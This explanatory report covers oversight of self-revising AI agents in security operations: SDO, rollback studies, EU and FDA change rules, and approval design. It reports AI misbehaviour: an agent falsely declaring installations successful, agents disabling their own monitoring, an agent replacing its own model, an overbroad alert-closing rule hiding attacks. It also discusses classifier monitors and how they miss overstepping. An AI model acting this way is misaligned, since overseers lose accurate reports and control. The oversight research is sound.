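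### The Self-Defining Operator

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that stores its rules in a form engineers can inspect and restore. The Self-Defining Operator (SDO) keeps applications running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines. After an agent repairs a fault, it writes a repair playbook and a detector, a small program that looks for similar faults and suggests the playbook. Agents can revise both after later incidents, but they can't change the model or the interface that detectors use to read the system's state.

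SDO saves every rule change as a commit in Git, a version-control system, so an engineer can compare the old and new text. A separate log, which agents can only add to, lists the detectors that fired in each incident and the playbooks the agent used. The automatic check before a commit is weak because it confirms only that a detector compiles and that the playbooks it names exist, not that the detector finds the right faults.

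Li and colleagues let SDO learn from 50 incidents, then froze its rules and tested it on 30 new incidents with familiar kinds of fault. SDO took a median of 282 seconds per incident, compared with 584 for the same agent without stored rules. It was no more successful, fully solving 18 incidents compared with 19 for the agent without rules. In another 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks nine times, but both versions of the agent solved 17 incidents.

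In a separate test on the familiar faults, only 48% of the playbooks that detectors suggested were relevant, and detectors found 73% of the relevant ones. SDO can tolerate these errors because an agent checks a suggested playbook against the live system before using it. A triage rule that closes alerts has no such check, so it would need to be far more accurate.

SDO also shows the value of separating the measure of success from the agent doing the work. When agents installed 11 applications from source code, a separate agent wrote the tests that decided whether each installation worked. All 11 passed an external check. Without the separate judge, the installing agent declared success every time, but only four applications passed.

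Li and colleagues call SDO's changes auditable and reversible, but their evaluation doesn't include a reversal. Although Git can restore an old playbook, an engineer would still have to search the log for repairs that agents made with the bad version and find any later playbooks that agents built from it.

### Staged release or rollback afterwards

A SOC may have less to reverse if it tries a rule on a few cases first. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* cites a recommended sequence: replay the change on past cases, try it in an isolated environment, release it to a small part of the live system, get an independent review, and release it more widely. The operator also sets the conditions for a rollback.

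A triage rule would benefit from an added stage in which the agent marks the alerts it would close but leaves them in the queue. With the backup rule, analysts would have seen 40 marked alerts on the first day. The stated reason accounts for only one of them, so the other 39 would have exposed the problem before any alerts were closed.

Releasing one change at a time makes problems easier to trace. The system in *AgentDevel* (2026) produces one candidate version per round. It counts the cases that the candidate newly passes and newly fails, then promotes or discards it.

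Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, measured the difference between testing before release and rolling back afterwards. They used simulated robots whose skills were neural networks, not written rules. Each of four runs had 13 training rounds, and in three rounds per run the researchers replaced the new version with a deliberately damaged one. They compared three policies on the 12 damaged versions.

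| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in performance | Undamaged versions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | None | 14.5% | None |
| Test before release | 12 of 12, before release | None | 22.5% |
| Release everything, roll back after a large drop | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% | None |

The test before release compared the old and new versions in 30 fresh trials each and rejected the new one if its average score was more than 10% lower. It rejected every damaged version, but this is weak evidence that the test works, because the researchers had chosen damage large enough for it to detect. The more useful result is that it also rejected more than a fifth of the undamaged versions, though some of those may have been worse than the versions they would have replaced.

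Rollback took effect when the robot's performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. It never reversed an undamaged version, but it could act only after performance had dropped. It missed three damaged versions, all in the same run, where the falls stayed within the 15% limit. Qin and colleagues conclude that operators should test before release and keep rollback as a second line of defence.

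The case for testing first is stronger in triage, because a rule can hide attacks without causing a visible drop in performance that would trigger a rollback. If a rule closed 40 alerts a day and staff took ten days to find a missed attack in their sample of closed alerts, they would have about 400 alerts to reopen.

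## What laws and supervisors say about systems that change after approval

Testing, logging and rollback are mostly the operator's choice. But in some industries the law requires an assessment before a product goes into use, and lawmakers have to decide when a later change requires another. Manufacturers would put off useful repairs if every change needed a new assessment, but without any reassessment the product in use could soon differ completely from the one that passed. The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both let a developer describe certain changes in advance and then make them without new approval.

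### Whether a security agent is high-risk

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if an outside body must assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

A triage agent at a power company may fall outside Annex III, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do the same, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. One of the Commission's draft examples, which closely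 resembles a SOC agent, is a system that monitors traffic on an energy grid's communication networks, alerts security staff to possible intrusions, and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

The exclusion depends on the word "solely". An agent that could also disconnect a substation's controllers would be harder to classify, because the system in the Commission's example has no part in physical operations. An agent that rated employees as possible insider threats might be high-risk because Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour.

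Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines also treat cybersecurity tools as potentially in scope under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, has since tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An agent that guards office computers would rarely qualify, but one built into an infusion pump might, because an intruder could change a patient's dose.

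According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the guidelines are not law, but market surveillance authorities will use them as a starting point, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Under the draft guidelines, most SOC agents are not high-risk, so the Act's provisions on later changes don't bind them. Those provisions do apply to self-revising agents in fields such as credit scoring, and a SOC could use the provisions as a model.

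### Substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into service, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a substantial modification.

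Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, adds that such changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

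A change to the operating rules can be substantial even if the model's weights stay the same. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department adjusts the scoring weights in a recruitment tool and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist, using settings the vendor supplied. The tool's risks may change even though nobody touches the code or training data. CERRE proposes that official guidance list revised system prompts, agent scaffolding and altered safety thresholds among the changes that may affect compliance. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

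Suppose the triage agent were high-risk, and its provider had documented that it may learn to close alerts from a named job on a named server. That description would cover a rule for the one backup server, but not the actual rule, which applies to the whole subnet. By hiding real attacks, the actual rule could also affect the agent's compliance with the accuracy requirement, and the company would then need a new assessment.

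The provider could avoid that result by writing a broader description, such as "the agent may adopt any triage rule that passes its test". CERRE points out that this choice is strategic, because a wider initial assessment leaves fewer changes to reassess later. But a very wide description gives an assessor little to examine, and it is unclear whether an authority would accept a test in place of a description of the changes themselves.

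Akhtyamov argues that an agent's revisions can meet Article 43(4) if the provider documents the possible edits and the admission gate in advance. This is plausible for the agent in the credit-screening simulation. Its library held two ownership checks and seven thresholds, and its rules could count any combination of five kinds of name match. That makes 2 × 7 × 2⁵ = 448 possible rule sets, plus some with in-between thresholds, so an assessor could test them all. Nobody could list every possible version of a skill written in ordinary language. The provider would instead have to limit what a new rule may do, for instance by capping the number of machines it covers. Akhtyamov presents the argument as a design proposal, and no supervisor has reviewed it.

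### Responsibility for an agent's own edits

Under Article 25(1)(b) of the Act, a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Article 25(1)(c) applies the same rule to anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then help the new one with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

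These rules are written for changes that somebody decided to make. Suppose the triage agent found that several data thefts involved departing staff and wrote itself a rule to score every employee's loyalty from their emails and working hours. It would have moved from monitoring machines to evaluating workers, a high-risk use, though nobody chose that purpose. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

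An operator can reduce this uncertainty by requiring a named person to approve any rule that makes the agent collect new kinds of data or judge people instead of alerts. The change record would then at least show who accepted the new purpose.

### Logging and human oversight

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. For a self-revising agent, the log would have to show when the rules changed, as well as alerts and verdicts. Akhtyamov offers the gate's hash-chained log of admitted and rejected edits as evidence for Article 12.

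Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each rule change, so an agent could revise its rules nightly and still comply. Being able to override the output would not have helped analysts with the backup rule, because they never saw the alerts it closed.

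Article 15(4) is more relevant to self-revision. It requires developers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. An agent creates this kind of loop when it treats its own decisions to close alerts as proof that similar alerts are harmless.

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, and to Annex I systems from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. Article 43 is in a later section that kept its original date, but it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

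The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems already in service on those dates from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore launch a self-revising credit agent in November 2027 and remain exempt until the agent's design changed significantly. Recital 39 requires full compliance after any significant design change, but it sets no threshold for when a long series of small edits amounts to one. The lender would need a copy of the agent's rules from launch day to judge how much the agent had changed.

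### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more to a SOC than the AI Act. It sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which could include a triage agent sold as software. Its Article 3(30) defines "substantial modification" much as the AI Act does.

CERRE describes draft Commission guidance on applying that definition to software updates. An update is more likely to be substantial if it introduces new threat vectors, makes new attack scenarios possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The backup rule meets at least the second criterion, because it lets an intruder steal credentials in the backup subnet without an analyst seeing the alert. A rule that only sends more alerts to analysts would usually meet none of them.

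The draft guidance covers updates, but a rule that an agent learns at one customer's site is not an update in the usual sense, and the manufacturer may never see it. The criteria would still be good questions for a SOC reviewer to ask, because they concern what an attacker could do after the change.

### Predetermined plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer applying to sell medical software that contains AI can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the software and the plan together, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined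 Change Control Plan* (2025).

The plan has three parts, which the FDA (2024) listed when it announced an earlier final version. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. A triage vendor could use the same form for a customer:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for a triage agent |
|---|---|
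| Planned modifications | The agent may close alerts from one scheduled job, on named machines and within stated hours |
| Protocol | Replay each rule on held-out alerts and on staged attacks that use the same machines; reject it after any missed attack |
| Impact assessment | Which attacks the rule could hide, what other rules it interacts with, and how analysts would discover a mistake |

The first part alone would exclude the backup rule, because the rule names no job, machine or hours. If the vendor had described the permitted changes more loosely, the staged attacks in the second part might still have exposed the problem. The third part calls for a written account of how a change could cause harm that the test would miss, and neither REFINE's gate nor Akhtyamov's produces one.

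A plan can still fail when several systems depend on each other. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The provider of the first system updates it under a plan declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was validated on the old estimates, so its performance may get worse even though nobody has changed it. In a SOC, a second agent might isolate laptops based on the triage agent's verdicts, so an impact assessment for a triage rule would have to cover the agents that act on the result.

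The FDA's approach also suits slow, planned improvement better than nightly revision. A manufacturer knows roughly what it wants to improve before it applies, but a triage agent writes rules in response to alerts that nobody has seen when the plan is written. The plan therefore has to describe what effects the rules may have before anyone knows which programs or servers they will concern.

### US bank guidance

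US banks used to have a general framework for approving and revising models. The Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 and the matching OCC Bulletin 2011-12 told banks how to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. Akhtyamov describes this kind of oversight as built around a versioned object with an owner, a test result and an approval. A loan scorecard fits that description well, since a bank can validate one version and use it until it approves the next.

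On April 17, 2026, the agencies replaced that framework with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve, Bulletin 2026-13 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and FIL-15-2026 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to Akhtyamov, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models, and the agencies said they would ask for information about banks' use of them.

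The guidance therefore does not cover a bank's self-revising triage or credit agents. Akhtyamov sees this as a reason to turn an agent's revisions back into versioned, tested and recorded changes, but acknowledges that the guidance does not endorse this design. The exclusion does not permit banks to run such agents without controls. A bank can voluntarily keep applying the older discipline to its agents, but it can't cite the new guidance to show that its procedure is adequate.

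### Who sets the limits

The schemes differ most in who has to agree to the limits within which a system may change without fresh approval.

| Scheme | Who writes the limits | Who agrees to them | A change beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, most Annex III uses | Provider | Provider, through its own assessment | Needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification |
| AI Act, Annex I products | Provider | An outside assessment body | Needs a new assessment if it is a substantial modification |
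| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer | FDA | May need a separate application |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | No limits for agents | Nobody under the guidance | Left to the bank's own rules |

In the first three, the developer proposes the limits, and the system plays no part in setting them. Changes are authorised in advance, much as ITIL standard changes are. The FDA's procedure is the clearest case of outside approval, because a body that neither wrote the plan nor sells the device must consent.

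The AI Act is less strict for most Annex III uses. Recital 43 of the 2026 amendment indicates that, within Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. For recruitment or credit scoring, the provider writes the limits and checks that they are sound. An authority can examine the system later, but by then the agent may have revised its rules many times.

The amendment prepares for outside assessment of agents where the law requires it. It creates a list of technologies for which assessment bodies can seek designation. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, and another includes agentic AI. An assessor who has only worked with fixed products may not know how to test an agent that revises its own rules.

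A typical self-editing SOC agent falls outside all four rows. It isn't a medical device, the draft EU guidelines exclude it from the critical-infrastructure category, and the US bank guidance leaves it out. So the limits on its revisions depend largely on the vendor's design and the customer's contract. A customer could ask the vendor for a plan with the FDA's three parts and have its own System Owner approve the plan before anyone switches on self-revision. The vendor would supply much of the evidence, so the contract should also let the customer run the tests on its own alerts.

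## Which rule changes should need outside approval

Where the law sets no limits, a SOC has to decide which of its agent's rule changes need outside approval. If no changes need it, nobody will question a rule such as "close credential-theft alerts from the backup subnet", but if every change does, reviewers may soon approve them without reading them. The decision depends on what makes a rule change dangerous and how many changes people can review carefully.

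### Five tests for a rule change

The most obvious test is how much harm a wrong rule could do, which security staff call its blast radius. A rule for a whole subnet can hide more attacks than a rule for one server, and a mistake about a payroll server does more harm than one about a lobby screen.

Harm matters less if staff can reverse it in time. Restoring an old text takes seconds, but nobody restores it until somebody notices the problem. An agent can therefore safely act alone only if

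time to notice + time to reverse < time for serious damage

The backup rule fails this test. Analysts took nine days to find it, but an intruder with stolen credentials could do serious damage within hours.

Restoring an agent's original rules can also fail to fully restore its behavior. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced an agent's cautious instructions with instructions to be decisive, let the agent store memories, then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. A second model scored how decisive the agent's answers were. The score was 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 after the edit and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two thirds of the shift remained. The experiment used only five tasks and one family of models, but it suggests that a SOC reversing a bad rule should also deal with the memories stored under it.

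Another test is whether people would notice errors caused by the rule change. Staff complain within minutes if an agent wrongly blocks a website, but if it wrongly closes an alert, the queue gets shorter and nobody complains.

A rule change may also widen the agent's powers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents write skills using only tools they already have permission to use, so that they can't exceed their original scope. That would stop a triage agent from giving itself a tool for deleting files, but not the backup rule, which used the agent's existing permission to close alerts, or the agent in Irregular's experiment, which replaced its own model using access it already had. The SOC should therefore ask what new outcomes the agent could cause, as well as which tools it would use.

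Finally, a change should need outside approval if it affects anything used to check the agent, such as its logs, its test cases, the sample of closed alerts that staff review, or the rule for who approves what.

Tallam combines some of these considerations in a score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

Here μ is how often the part changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily people can reverse a change, and o is how easily they can observe one. The small number ε prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, an agent's written description of itself scores 0.02, its memory 0.61 and its weights 0.90.

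The score is a poor way to decide which changes need approval, because it multiplies its factors and has no term for the harm a mistake would cause. An approval rule that changes once a year has a μ close to zero, so its score is also close to zero, however much damage a change could do. It is safer to treat each test as a separate reason to ask for approval.

### Where published policies draw the line

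Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which SANS has published in summary, limits what AI systems can do alone by kind of action. The table has one row for each security workflow in which an AI system's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. It sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each kind its own level of autonomy, from fully manual to fully independent. A person must approve any action that staff can't undo before the damage spreads. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes without approval but need it for each permanent deletion. If the agent moves emails to a recoverable quarantine instead, it can handle routine removals without approval.

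Under the matrix, an agent earns autonomy through its record, and every grant of autonomy expires. A significant change to the model also reopens the decision to grant autonomy, because the agent earned it with the old model. The same reasoning applies to a large rule change, since a record earned under skill version 41 is weak evidence of how the agent will perform under version 42.

When a SOC applies the matrix to a rule change, it has to classify the edit by what it will make the agent do to later alerts. A SOC that looked only at the act of adding a line to a skill could class the backup rule as writing that staff can easily undo, and wrongly conclude that it needs no approval.

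*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) instead divides changes by level. Its framework, developed at Google Cloud, leaves the original agent unchanged and applies correction rules to its output. Experts in the business approve rules that correct particular kinds of cases. Several stakeholders must approve changes to the agent's core logic or to the "constitution" of business rules and settings above it.

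Before an expert approves a correction rule, ordinary code checks its format, confirms that it applies to the case that prompted it, and runs it on a sample of other cases. If the rule applies to cases it shouldn't, a language model narrows it. After three failed attempts, the expert sees the rule with a warning. The model can't skip these steps, but they might still miss the backup rule's flaw. If the sample holds no other alerts from the subnet, the test won't show that the rule is too broad.

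In Agent Gym, the same expert may request a correction and approve it, which isn't outside approval. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues suggest that some organisations add a second approval from an administrator or senior manager. They have built the framework for invoice processing but report no error rates, so it is unclear how many bad rules the experts would catch.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a simpler policy in the repository of job applications and deadlines: "Records are appended, rules are asked". Agents could add log entries, vocabulary items and job leads on their own, but had to ask before editing any rule file, skill or check. Software can enforce such a policy file by file, and the agent never has to judge how risky its edits are.

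But records can also influence what an agent does. One failure in that repository happened because an agent quoted a decision from an old log entry after a newer entry had reversed it. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, stored cases led agents to repeat harmful actions even though no one had edited their instructions. A SOC that adopts this policy should treat any record the agent consults before a decision as part of the agent's rules.

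Anthropic relies more on review afterwards for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a model-based classifier, instead of a person, decides whether to approve risky actions. File edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can review them later through version control. But by default, the classifier's rules block an agent from disabling logs or changing its own permission settings.

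Reviewing changes after they are made works better for code than for triage rules. New code usually doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it, so a developer has time to read it, but an agent can start closing alerts within seconds of adding a line to a skill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a person review each new skill before high-stakes use, and gives health care, finance and law as examples. Work in a security operations center (SOC) seems to qualify too.

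### Six changes compared

The table applies the five tests to six changes that a triage agent might propose. The ratings are judgements about the invented company, and some could differ for another network.

| Rule change | Harm if wrong | Reversible in time? | Errors visible? | Wider powers? | Touches the checks? | Suggested route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known-bad address | Staff or partners lose a service | Usually | Yes | No | No | Pre-approved, with an expiry date |
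| Close a class of alerts | Attacks go unseen | No | Rarely | Yes, it decides more cases alone | Partly, because analysts see fewer alerts | Outside approval |
| Raise a threshold from 10 failed logins to 50 | Slow attacks raise no alert | No | Rarely | No | Partly, for the same reason | Outside approval |
| Add automatic account lockout | Staff and services lose access | For a few accounts | Yes | Yes | Only if it can lock out the agent's overseers | Outside approval, then automatic within a cap |
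| Edit the test set | Bad rules pass later | No | Rarely | Indirectly | Yes | Outside approval |
| Edit the approval rule | Bad rules skip review later | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Outside approval from the System Owner |

Raising an alert threshold is a seemingly minor change that can be harder to reverse than closing alerts. Analysts can reopen a closed alert because it leaves a record. If the agent raises the threshold, events below it never create alerts, so analysts have to search the raw logs for attacks they missed, if the company still has those logs.

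The direction of a change matters as well as its type. Lowering the same threshold from 10 failed logins to 5 would produce more alerts, and analysts would notice the extra work on the first day. The SOC could allow that change immediately and review it afterwards, unless it expected more alerts than its analysts could handle.

### When stricter rules do harm

An agent should need outside approval to tighten some of its rules, as well as to loosen them, because stricter rules can disrupt legitimate work. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, one analyst thought an accidental account lockout was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock the account the next day. But a SOC manager in the same study warned that blocking a legitimate partner's domain or isolating a critical server disrupts the business.

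Both can be right, because a lockout takes longer to reverse when it affects more accounts. If a faulty rule locks 400 accounts, and two help-desk workers each take three minutes to check and unlock an account, the last employee gets back in after ten hours of work.

Some accounts belong to programs rather than people. The same SOC manager said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backup jobs as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night resemble data theft. If the agent had also been able to lock the account that runs those jobs, the company might have lost its backups. An attacker could also use the rule to lock out the staff trying to stop the attack, by entering wrong passwords for their accounts.

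An outside approver could handle most of this by approving the lockout rule once, with limits. The rule might allow the agent to lock at most five ordinary accounts an hour, and never an administrator's account or one that a program uses. The agent could then lock accounts immediately within those limits. A rule for blocking known-bad addresses needs similar limits, including a list of partners the agent may never block, because an attacker might plant a legitimate address in a log to make the agent block it.

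### Logging, tests and approval rules

The argument for always requiring outside approval of changes to these three things is that one edit can weaken every later check. If the agent removes credential-theft cases from its test set, the gate will admit the backup rule and any similar rule that follows. The mistake is also hard to discover, because the tests still pass without those cases. Staff then have to restore the test set and retest every rule the gate has admitted since the edit.

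An agent may make such a change without hostile intent, simply because a log slows it down or a failed test keeps it from finishing a task. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The argument against requiring outside approval for changes to checks is that checks need maintenance too. Akhtyamov's gate rejected hundreds of correct changes when its stored answers were out of date. If a full disk stops a log from recording, waiting until Monday for approval to fix it leaves the SOC with no record of the weekend. Such changes may not be rare. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, 38 failures led to new or altered code, such as checks, scripts and settings, while 23 led to written rules.

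The argument for outside approval is stronger because the approver can consent to routine maintenance in advance. The System Owner could let the agent add log storage, or add a test case based on an attack that an analyst has confirmed. All other changes would wait for approval, including deletions, changed answers and looser limits. The agent must not decide for itself which edits count as maintenance, so fixed code should check each edit against a list the agent can't change.

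Even adding a test case can do harm, because a case with the wrong answer can make the gate reject good rules or admit bad ones. Adding a case should therefore be pre-approved only if an analyst has confirmed the answer.

### How carefully people review

All of this assumes that approvers notice bad changes. Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, but Anthropic gives no sample size or period for that figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

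If 97% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were asked to approve an agent's commands while working on a coding task. At one point, the software replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

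The testers weren't protecting their own systems, so engineers at work might do better. Anthropic also sells the product that the study's results favour. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% in the study suggests that people pay less attention after a long run of requests.

People may read rule changes more carefully than commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rule change resembles a plan in that both are short texts about future behaviour. A rejection doesn't show that the user found an error, though, since they may just prefer another approach.

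In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, SOC practitioners from 17 organisations rated five risks of using language models, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. Over-reliance is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it. The SOC manager who described the backup alerts said it develops when a tool works well for a while, staff skip a review because that is easier, and then they skip it "again and again". A few practitioners admitted that they don't always check a model's output. These interview accounts don't measure how often this happens.

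An agent's explanation of a rule change may not help the reviewer judge it. One engineer in the study observed that a model can give sound reasoning even when its answer is wrong. If the agent justified the backup rule with a fluent paragraph about nightly jobs, the reviewer might find it convincing and not check which machines the subnet contains.

Reviewers may also not know why an alert is harmless. Moosmann and colleagues gave analysts about five minutes per case. In one case, the alerts came from developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed. Eleven of the 12 analysts correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave an adequate reason. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained that information was missing, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the inventory.

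That gap matters more for approving rules than for closing single alerts. An analyst can correctly dismiss a single backup alert because it looks normal. To approve a rule that dismisses such alerts, the analyst has to know why they are normal, since the reason determines which machines and hours the rule may cover. An approval form could therefore have the analyst name the cause and point to the evidence before seeing the agent's explanation.

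### How much reviewers can handle

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewer who faces too much material under time pressure may approve it without properly checking it. It argues that the useful questions are when to ask for approval and what information to give the approver.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's ledger gives a rough idea of the volume. The 23 written rules and 38 pieces of code make 61 changes in about six weeks, or ten a week, for one person using three agent tools. Suppose a SOC has 12 agents that each propose ten changes a week. If R is the number of proposals, s is the share that needs outside approval, and t is the time for each review, the weekly load is

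L = R × s × t

If 120 proposals all go to outside review and each takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 40 hours, or one full-time reviewer. Twenty minutes is enough to read a rule and glance at its test results. If the reviewer also looks up the affected machines and checks which attacks the rule could hide, each review might take an hour, for a total of 120 hours.

If fixed limits allow the SOC to pre-approve 80% of the proposals, 24 a week remain. At an hour each, these take 24 hours, or about five reviews each working day. Reviewing every proposal for 20 minutes would take 40 hours, so the reviewers save time overall and can spend three times as long on each change that matters. But the saving depends on sound limits. A bad rule could be pre-approved without individual review, so staff should still check a sample of the pre-approved rules.

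The measured rate comes from one person's repository, where failures prompted the changes. An agent that revises itself every night could propose far more changes. The SOC could then limit the agent to submitting its best five proposals each week.

### When waiting is dangerous

Security teams may object that attackers won't wait for an approver. One analyst in the interviews argued that acting late is riskier than acting on a model's mistake, and heads of security said the number of alerts makes automation essential. DORA's findings on formal approval also support this objection.

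The objection is strongest for rules that block or contain an attack, and the SOC can pre-approve many of those within limits. The objection is much weaker for rules that close alerts. If the owner takes three days to review the backup rule, analysts see three more false alarms from the nightly job and lose about half an hour.

Some urgent changes won't fit any limits written in advance. The SOC can let these take effect immediately but expire after, say, four hours unless an outside approver confirms them. When a rule expires, the software should undo the rule's effects, for example by unlocking accounts it locked. The agent must not be able to renew the rule by itself, because it could then keep a four-hour rule running all day without approval.

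Closing alerts can occasionally be urgent too. A faulty detection rule might raise 5,000 alerts an hour and hide the real ones. An emergency rule could then move those alerts to a separate queue without closing them, and return them to the main queue when the rule expires.

An emergency rule needs a cap on the number of machines or accounts it can affect as well as an expiry time, because a mistake can spread widely before the rule expires. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in well under four hours, but the update had already crashed millions of machines.

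### Who counts as outside

An analyst on the same shift can count as an outside approver if the agent does not control the analyst's tools or instructions. One analyst in the interviews described a "four-eyes principle" for playbooks, under which at least two people must agree before the SOC releases one.

The analyst whose dismissals led to the backup rule would be a poor approver, because they have already called the alert harmless 14 times and might treat the rule as a summary of those verdicts. A manager whose bonus depends on a short queue has a financial reason to approve it. Any approver also needs direct access to the logs and the inventory, because someone who sees only the agent's summary cannot independently find out what it omits.

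A second AI model can meet some of these conditions. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), far more than the testers did. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The classifier also doesn't see the agent's tool output, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its task.

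This separation is important because a second pass can be called a review without being independent. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, triage agents made more errors when they reviewed their own decisions with the earlier reasoning still in view.

Even a separate model can misjudge consent. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A model reviewing the backup rule could likewise mistake 14 dismissals for consent to a rule covering the whole subnet.

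In the experiment, adding a person after the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused just six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it blocked (15%). People may have found the same commands hard to recognise, so a SOC can't assume that two reviewers will make unrelated errors.

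Recognising a dangerous command is also easier than judging a rule. Yang, He and Zhou tested AI reviewers on instruction files and found that they missed nearly all the concerns human reviewers had raised. A model that is good at recognising dangerous commands could still approve a rule that sounds sensible but applies to the wrong machines.

A second model can reasonably reject proposals or confirm that a change fits pre-approved limits. The evidence doesn't support letting it alone approve rules that hide their own errors or affect the checks. Those decisions also need someone accountable for them. In the interviews, one head of security asked whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would be responsible if a model's mistake let ransomware through, and added that customers "want accountability".
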